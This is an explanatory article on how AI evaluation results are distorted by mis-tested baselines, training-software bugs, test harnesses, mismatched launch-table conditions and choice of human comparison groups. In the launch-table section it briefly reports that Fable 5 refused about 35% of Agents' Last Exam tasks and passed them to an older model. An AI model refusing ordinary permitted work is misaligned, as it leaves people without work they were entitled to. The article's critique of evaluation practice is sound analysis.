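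The comparison in the updated study is also uneven. Cheng and colleagues put considerable work into improving simulated annealing but ran AlphaChip mostly on its default settings. They also left out a newer option in Google's software that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to test the original claim. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the superiority Google claimed for AlphaChip in 2021, but weaker evidence about the best Google can do with it now.

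Goldie and colleagues point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses AlphaChip layouts in its chips. That shows the method is useful, but not that it beats a well-run conventional program on the same designs. Outsiders can't check whether it does because Google has not released all the code and data behind the *Nature* paper. Other researchers are still trying to match human designers. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for learning too little from each layout it tries and proposes learning from experts' layouts instead.

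## Language-model training gains measured from a mis-tested starting model

When researchers develop a way to train language models, their baseline is often the same model before training. They test it on a set of problems, train it, test it again on the same problems and report the difference as the gain from their method. Both tests usually use the same settings, but the comparison can still mislead if the starting model performs badly under those settings and training mostly teaches it to cope with them.

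Most of these papers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Many of the experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of openly released models from Alibaba, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

### How training can repair a test

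An answer parser is a program that finds the final answer in a model's text, often by looking for a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. With such a parser, a model that solves the problem but leaves out the box gets no credit. A model's score can also be lowered by a prompt layout that doesn't suit the model, a poor choice of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, or a length limit that cuts off the solution before the answer.

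Training can fix several of these problems without making the model better at mathematics. The model is rewarded only for solutions that the program can read, so it learns to box its answers and finish within the limit.

If a test setting lowers a model's score by 15 points both before and after training, the effect cancels out of the reported gain. If it lowers the score only before training, the reported gain includes those 15 points.

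### Seven papers checked against better starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting models' scores reported in seven widely shared papers with scores from Qwen's official releases or from standardized tests. In most of the papers, the starting model's reported score was so low that the real gain from training was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested correctly.

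The standardized scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which ran many models in one setup with settings tuned for each. Prabhu also helped lead that study, so the two critiques are not independent.

The table uses those scores to correct the MATH-500 results of two of the seven papers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with several kinds of reward, some deliberately useless. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a single math problem.

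| Paper and training | Model | Reported start | Standardized start | Reported end | Reported gain | Gain from standardized start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Same, incorrect answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Same, random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
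| Same, any boxed answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Same, one problem | R1-Distill-1.5B | 71.0 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 9.0 | −4.9 |

The last column compares a trained model tested in the paper's setup with an untrained model tested in a better one. The trained model might also have scored higher in the better setup, in which case the column understates its gain. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, but they asked researchers to release model weights and individual answers in future, which would let others check.

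This objection is strong for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that learned from worked solutions by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues cut off its solutions at 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768. The trained model might also have scored higher with the longer limit, so its negative gain doesn't show that training harmed it.

Other results suggest that the last column is about right for the Qwen math models. Wang and colleagues also tested Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 1.5B model, which had already learned to follow requests. It scored 73.4 in their setup and 74.7 in the standardized one, so their setup lowered the untuned model's score much more than that of a model that had already learned the format. Training the instruction-tuned version on one problem raised its score by only 1.2 points.

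Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested a trained model, Oat-Zero, and its starting model in the same standardized setup. On MATH-500, the 7B version gained 15.1 points and the 1.5B version gained 21.8, close to the corrected gains of 14.2 and 21.9 in the table. About half of the 29.1-point gain from correct answers therefore seems to be real.

Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official default prompt, so their low starting score did not come from an unusual choice of prompt. But they also found that making the untrained 7B model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4. That one sentence raised the score slightly more than 300 steps of training the model to box its answers did. The score during that training had reached 71.4 after 150 steps before falling, so the measured gain also depends on when the researchers stopped.

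Wang and colleagues acknowledged that fixing the format explained much of the gain from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set. Two smaller choices also widened the gap between the starting and trained models. They saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average on the test sets, and picking the best of many versions favors the trained model. They also tested the starting model at a lower numerical precision than the trained ones. At the higher precision, the untrained 1.5B model scored 39.6 instead of 36.0.

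A summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, describes similar problems in the other papers. One of them, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards a model for being confident, whether or not its answer is right. On a set of school word problems, the untrained model often failed to follow the required answer format. When its answers were boxed, the untrained model beat the trained model's reported score. In another paper, the trained model did not beat the untrained model's official score, which Qwen had measured with worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fully fair when the trained model got no examples, but argue that training that really improves reasoning should beat a method that needs no training.

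### Thirty questions

A low start is not the only way to exaggerate a training gain. Many papers use AIME'24, a high-school competition with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how far scores moved when they changed only the conditions of the test:

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points on AIME'24, and 13 on the 40-question AMC'23 |
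| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Cutoff for excluding unlikely words | Up to 8 points |
| Computer hardware | Up to 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Testing software | Usually 1 to 2 points, but 4.5 for one model |

The seed sets the random choices a model makes while generating text. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs with different seeds. For R1-Distill-1.5B, single runs on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 1.5. But AIME'24 has only 30 questions, and a model could still happen to do well on those particular questions, however many runs are averaged.

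R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7 on AIME'24 in the standardized setup. Open-RS3, which other researchers trained from that model, averaged only 29.7, compared with its published score of 46.7. The problem here was the trained model's inflated score, not a weak baseline. DeepScaleR, also trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, fell from a published 43.1 to 37.0 but still scored 8.3 points higher than the starting model.

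### Why random rewards could help

Shao and colleagues argued that training brings out abilities the model already has, not that random rewards teach it mathematics, and the critics largely agree. But the low starting score exaggerated the size of the effect. Random rewards appeared to produce 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers, but only 46% when measured from the standardized starting score.

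Their explanation centers on a habit of Qwen's math models, which often write Python code while solving a problem even though they can't run it. Before training, 65% of the 7B model's solutions contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with useless rewards raised the share containing code to 90% or more. Across the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

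Shao and colleagues showed that random rewards can push the model toward words it already preferred because of clipping, a limit that the training algorithm, GRPO, places on how far one update can change the probability of a word. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards and penalties should otherwise cancel out. Without clipping, the runs did not reliably improve, and some got better or worse by chance.

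Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. A standard algorithm behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever option the model initially favored. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems or close copies. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates memorized answers, and traces this to particular layers of the network. Its tests treat questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. Some evidence from Shao and colleagues fits either account. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, useless and weak rewards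 changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

The effect also mostly disappeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models generally stayed level or got worse with useless rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only with correct answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such claims on different models and tasks. They measured each model's existing strength by checking whether at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeded. Many of the surprising results, including those from training on a single example, appeared only where the model was already strong, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on the harder tasks.

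### Bugs in the training software

A starting model can also be weak because it was trained badly, and no change to the test will reveal that problem. The standard recipe for a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several research groups proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two stages, and reported that these beat the standard recipe. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened many of those groups' baselines.

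The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into pieces, adds up the adjustments from each piece, and then updates the model. Starting in September 2024, DeepSpeed used only the first piece's adjustments if it was keeping some of its data in the computer's main memory. With eight pieces, the update would leave out seven-eighths of the batch, and no error message would appear.

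The smaller bug was in OpenRLHF, a program built on DeepSpeed. The program averaged the error within each piece and then averaged the pieces without weighting them by length. If one piece had 100 words and another had 900, each word in the shorter piece would count nine times as much as each word in the longer one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each configuration. With both bugs present, fine-tuning alone averaged 48.3 over six tests. The average was 49.1 with only the OpenRLHF bug fixed, 53.4 with only the DeepSpeed bug fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate program that never had the DeepSpeed bug gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct. The mixed-policy methods ran on software without DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baselines they were compared with.

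With the bugs fixed, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six math tests, 3.8 points above the best published mixed-policy result, from a method called SRFT. SRFT's baseline had a different fault, a learning rate one-tenth of what the other papers used. SRFT's published lead over fine-tuning was about 6 points, but it fell to 2.1 against a better-tuned baseline. SRFT still did better than the standard recipe on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9.

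Extra compute doesn't explain the standard recipe's lead. A shortened version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, averaged 55.6 with 55% of the compute used by LUFFY, one of the mixed-policy methods. On Llama-3.1-8B the full recipe led by 22.2 points, but the closest competing method's score came from a paper that used a simpler prompt.

Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the fine-tuning setup in two of the five papers they compared. They note that a mixed-policy stage might still help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which none of the papers had tried. Their results overturn the published comparisons but do not show that mixing the two kinds of training is useless.

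### Gains from a correctly tested start

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested starting models and their trained versions in the same standardized setup, so their results show which gains remain:

| Trained model | Type of training | MATH-500 | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
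| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 84.9 → 84.2 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 77.1 → 88.3 | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not yet learned to reason at length. It did much less for R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. Of the variants trained from it, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across the tests. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions gave large gains that carried over to the newer AIME'25.

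Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 but almost nothing on AIME'25, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests. Another weakness of the baseline is that Alibaba already offered an instruction-tuned version of the starting model, which scored 82.9 on MATH-500, higher than Oat-Zero. Open Reasoner Zero, by contrast, beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six tests.

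Reinforcement learning can also improve a properly fine-tuned model. In Limozin and colleagues' corrected runs, it raised the math average from 52.2 to 57.0 on Qwen and from 33.9 to 43.7 on Llama. These gains are far larger than the variation between their three runs. On Qwen, though, the gain was again much smaller on AIME'25 (1.6 points) than on AIME'24 (6.8 points).

All of these training runs were small by the standards of the leading companies. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the random-reward experiments, argued in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the small-scale open research was partly about formatting. He expected reinforcement learning with far more computing power to teach models new behavior, which experiments of this size could not test.

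## Frontier model scores under different harnesses

The leading companies' finished models can also score far below their ability when the test setup doesn't suit them. The biggest dispute about this in 2026 involved ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by experimenting. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

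ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps another 55 semi-private, uses them for official scores, and asks the companies whose models it tests not to retain them. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its low score puzzled OpenAI's researchers, so they examined the harness.

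### What the July harness discarded

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. Sol writes private reasoning before each move to try out ideas and make plans, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in long games Sol lost the record of its early moves.

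OpenAI reran the public games through its own API with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but it already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and had not designed them for these games.

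The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The scores aren't comparable because Sol played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games in ARC Prize's harness. In that harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If OpenAI's settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, and if they had added the same 25 points, it would have reached about 33%. Opus 5's score lies between those estimates, so the July results could not show which model was ahead.

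Opus 5 might have done better under other conditions too. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the short testing window left time for only one setting of reasoning effort, which is how much a model thinks before it acts. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the chipmaker Nvidia later built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

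When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games at six effort levels in each of two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The new Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's features for preserving private reasoning and compacting long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider's harness |
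|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored higher and cost less in the provider's harness at every effort level. The higher scores therefore did not come from spending more on computation, such as by sampling many answers and keeping the best.

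Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the provider's harness had little or no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that level must have come from other differences, such as how the harness handled the earlier conversation.

Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. A model that can't reason privately may reason more in its visible replies, which this harness can carry forward. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

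### 99.9% against 7.8%

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The other two scores came from ARC Prize's standard harness. TNW reports that the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely, and admits that its own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the harness.

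In July, OpenAI argued that 7.8% badly understated what Sol could do, but in September it used that score as the baseline for Sol's successor.

The headline gap is 92.1 points. With the standard harness as the matched condition, 54.9 of those points remain as a real gap and 37.2 come from giving Astra a better harness. Nobody published a semi-private score for Sol in the provider's harness, but the two rough estimates above, 22% and 33%, allow a second split:

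| Matched harness | Real gap | Baseline shortfall | Favorable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.9 | 0 | 37.2 |
| Provider's (estimated) | 67 to 77 | 15 to 25 | 0 |

The mismatch inflated the advance in both rows, but Astra was still far ahead of Sol in both. The real gap is probably larger in the provider's harness because Astra seems to have gained more points from it than Sol did. TNW calls 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like comparison, and it is the only one that uses two measured scores. Both models had restricted memory in that comparison, though, and the gap could be wider with their usual memory.

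### Did the standard harness change?

The figure of 54.9 rests on the assumption that Sol in July and Astra in September were tested with the same standard harness. OpenAI's July description and ARC Prize's September one differ in wording but are compatible. In both, the harness discards private reasoning and the model can carry forward visible notes. In a September post reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), ARC Prize called the provider's harness "new", and ARC Prize's fuller write-up mentions no change to the standard one. The two scores therefore probably come from the same setup, though ARC Prize does not say so explicitly.

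ARC Prize did change the standard harness before either test. It explained in a 1 June thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that under the original instructions, GPT and Gemini models replied with only a move, such as "ACTION1", while other models thought out loud in their replies. The harness kept only the visible text, so the GPT and Gemini models passed almost nothing on to their next turn. The new instructions stated that the harness would carry a model's text forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000.

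Comparisons between scores from before and after 1 June are therefore doubtful. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, measured before the change. OpenAI's July article mentioned that score alongside Sol's 7.8%, though the old instructions had disadvantaged GPT-5.5 in particular. Sol may still be much better at the games, but nobody knows how GPT-5.5 would have scored with the new instructions.

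The budget may also have differed between July and September. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, two of them almost five times the limit. In the June thread, ARC Prize said that Opus 4.8 had gone over the limit and that it would introduce a maximum cost per game. If ARC Prize enforced that maximum on Sol but not on Astra, some of the 54.9 points would reflect the larger budget.

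### One shared interface or production settings

ARC Prize defends the standard harness mainly because it compares models under the same conditions. Its testing policy also aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none gets extra information or strategy. ARC Prize also argues from the test's purpose, which is to measure how close AI is to learning new skills as efficiently as people. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize thinks a future general AI shouldn't need outside help to solve new tasks.

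OpenAI argues that a test that deletes a model's private reasoning during a long task measures a system hardly anyone uses, because OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. It also found that other evaluators using generic harnesses had deleted the reasoning without knowing it. It recommended that anyone comparing models use its production settings.

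The June episode is good evidence that a shared interface can disadvantage some models. The original instructions were identical for every model, but they suited models that happened to write out their reasoning. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If ARC Prize did use the older interface, Sol and Opus 5 did not have the same memory even in the standard harness.

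Still, the standard harness measures a useful skill. Because a model keeps only its notes, it has to recognize what it will need later and write it down. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans more precisely than other models, in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. Better notes plausibly explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in the same harness. But a person playing the games remembers their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so a low score may reflect poor note-taking rather than an inability to learn the game.

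Production settings have a different problem, because each provider chooses its own. In response to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he accepted general settings that a provider had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. This excluded any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

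Chollet's first rule matters because a specialized harness can raise scores without making a model better at learning new games. The Duke harness, for example, was designed around a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on a different game.

ARC Prize's policy is now to report results from the two harnesses separately and label each one. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain how the harnesses differ. But its summary list, *Results*, gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, and puts GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column as 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. Readers who use only that list will make the same mismatched comparison as readers of OpenAI's launch table.

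### A ranking that depends on the harness

By November 2026, the choice of harness could decide which of two leading models came first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* from the same month.

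ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. This score presumably comes from the provider's harness, since it is so far above 79%. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points when both models use their providers' features, and Fable 5.2 leads by about 9 points when both use the shared interface.

Neither lead is secure, because ARC Prize does not average repeated runs and the earlier Astra's standard scores varied by eight points across its three highest effort levels. In the provider's harness, both models also score so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish them. The standard harness still leaves room to measure progress. Astra's best score in the standard harness rose by 7.6 points between September and November, while its score in the provider's harness could rise by only a tenth of a point.

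### Unlike conditions in one row

Companies mixed test conditions in launch tables before most of these tests involved agents. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score came from a method that sampled 32 worked answers to each question, while GPT-4 answered each question once after seeing five examples. Google's technical report also gave scores under matched conditions. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the 32-sample method, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with the five-example method.

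In February 2025, xAI published a chart of its Grok 3 models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The chart included scores based on the most common of 64 answers, but left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. o3-mini-high was ahead when only the models' first answers were compared.

The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has several rows of this kind besides the one for ARC-AGI-3. These are some of its coding scores:

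| Test | Astra | Sol | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | – |

Astra received extra instructions on the two FrontierCode tests, according to a footnote attached only to its scores. They told it to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI took them largely from the instructions Astra gets in Codex and did not optimize them for the test, but they could still raise its scores if the graders reward those practices. OpenAI gave no score without them, so readers cannot tell how much of Astra's lead over Sol, 3.9 points on one test and 5.8 on the other,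 came from the model. Astra led Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by only 0.9 points on the Extended test, and even with the instructions it scored slightly below Fable 5 on both tests.

The table's last row has no score for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 led the index with 70, three points above Astra, although Artificial Analysis may have published that result after OpenAI made the table. The ARC-AGI-3 row also lacks Anthropic's Fable models, for which ARC Prize had no scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms would have let Anthropic keep the private questions.

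Other rows mix different versions of a test or different ways of handling refusals. On BenchCAD, the Claude models' scores come from a version with three modifications. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the table gives Fable 5 a single score of 48.7%. The test's evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to an older model, so they reported results both with and without those tasks. OpenAI was more careful with OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, using Claude scores from the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified ones.

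The table gives each model's highest score at any level of effort, which favors models tested at more levels. Astra was tested at six levels in the provider's harness, and Opus 5 at one in the standard harness. Taking the highest score made little difference to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, where the best of its six scores was 1.6 points above their average. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure matches the result at high effort, which was the best of the six.

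OpenAI also changed some baselines after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the launch page and found changes to five measures. Sol's score on a recent set of software exploits rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, because the new figure used a level of effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra scored 97.6% on the same problems, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run.

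## People as the comparison: who was tested, with what tools and time

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 is relative to a human baseline, so it depends partly on how ARC Prize tested people. Anyone who measures a human baseline has to decide whom to recruit, which tools to allow, how much time to give people and how to pay them. They can also repeat the test with different people or better tools, unlike the organizers of a match against a champion.

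### Which test-takers GPT-4 beat

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score in the top tenth of test-takers. The claim illustrates how much the choice of comparison group matters, because the same score can rank higher or lower against different test-takers.

OpenAI reported 298 points out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared that score with several groups:

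| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July candidates in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The February group includes many people who failed in July, and these repeat takers score much lower than candidates in general. The last two rows are estimates based on statistical assumptions. Martínez also questioned how graders had marked GPT-4's essays, and lower marks would reduce every percentile in the table.

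GPT-4 passed regardless of the comparison group. But for a reader who took "top tenth" to mean better than most lawyers, the relevant comparison is in the bottom row, where GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on essays.

The human scores in a single paper can come from very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a way of giving models visual information, uses human reference scores from three benchmarks. The people tested were members of the general public for one benchmark, 106 people from the recruitment site Prolific for another, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree for the third.

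### Doctors with and without their references

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against physicians and measured how much tools add to a human score. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis.

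MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or challenging the leading diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3, it got 79.9% of cases right in a low-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Most of this accuracy came from o3 itself, which scored 78.6% with a simple prompt.

The human baseline was 21 physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, which was the basis for Microsoft's headline claim of four times the accuracy of physicians. But Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly to stop them from finding the published cases and partly to measure what they could do unaided.

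In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of its study in *Science* in which physicians could use textbooks and the internet, as Lapid (2026) reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal's cases. Physicians scored 36% with references and 22% without them.

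References therefore narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. If physicians with references are the fair comparison, the original baseline was 14 points too low, which accounts for a little under a quarter of the gap. MAI-DxO still had a large lead, at 2.3 times the physicians' accuracy, down from almost four times. The 14 points may overstate how much references help with diagnosis, because some physicians could have found the published case online.

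The choice of cases mattered about as much as the references. The journal chooses its cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and they cover so many fields that no single doctor could be expert in all of them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

In practice, a generalist with a baffling case would refer the patient to a specialist. EconoTimes notes that even the 2026 study compared MAI-DxO only with individual physicians, not with specialist teams. In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration ran several simulated panels and combined their answers, while each physician worked alone. None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

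The physicians may also have hurried. The 2025 study set no time limit, but it asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so more thorough work might have raised the baseline. The best physician scored 41%, still far below MAI-DxO. If all 21 physicians had been equally good, the highest score would be expected to be roughly 33% with about 36 cases each, so some were probably better than others.

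The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while MAI-DxO's headline scores covered all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so comparing both on those 56 would have slightly widened MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and physicians will evaluate the same patients independently. Real patients would replace the simulated ones, but the comparison would still depend on which physicians take part and what help they can use.

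### Two hours or thirty-two

In METR's *RE-Bench* study (Wijk et al., 2024), whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. Both attempted the same seven machine learning research tasks, such as making graphics-processor code run faster. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution.

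| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. An expert may spend much of the first two hours understanding the code, so someone stopped at that point has produced few results. With more time, the experts improved more than the agents did.

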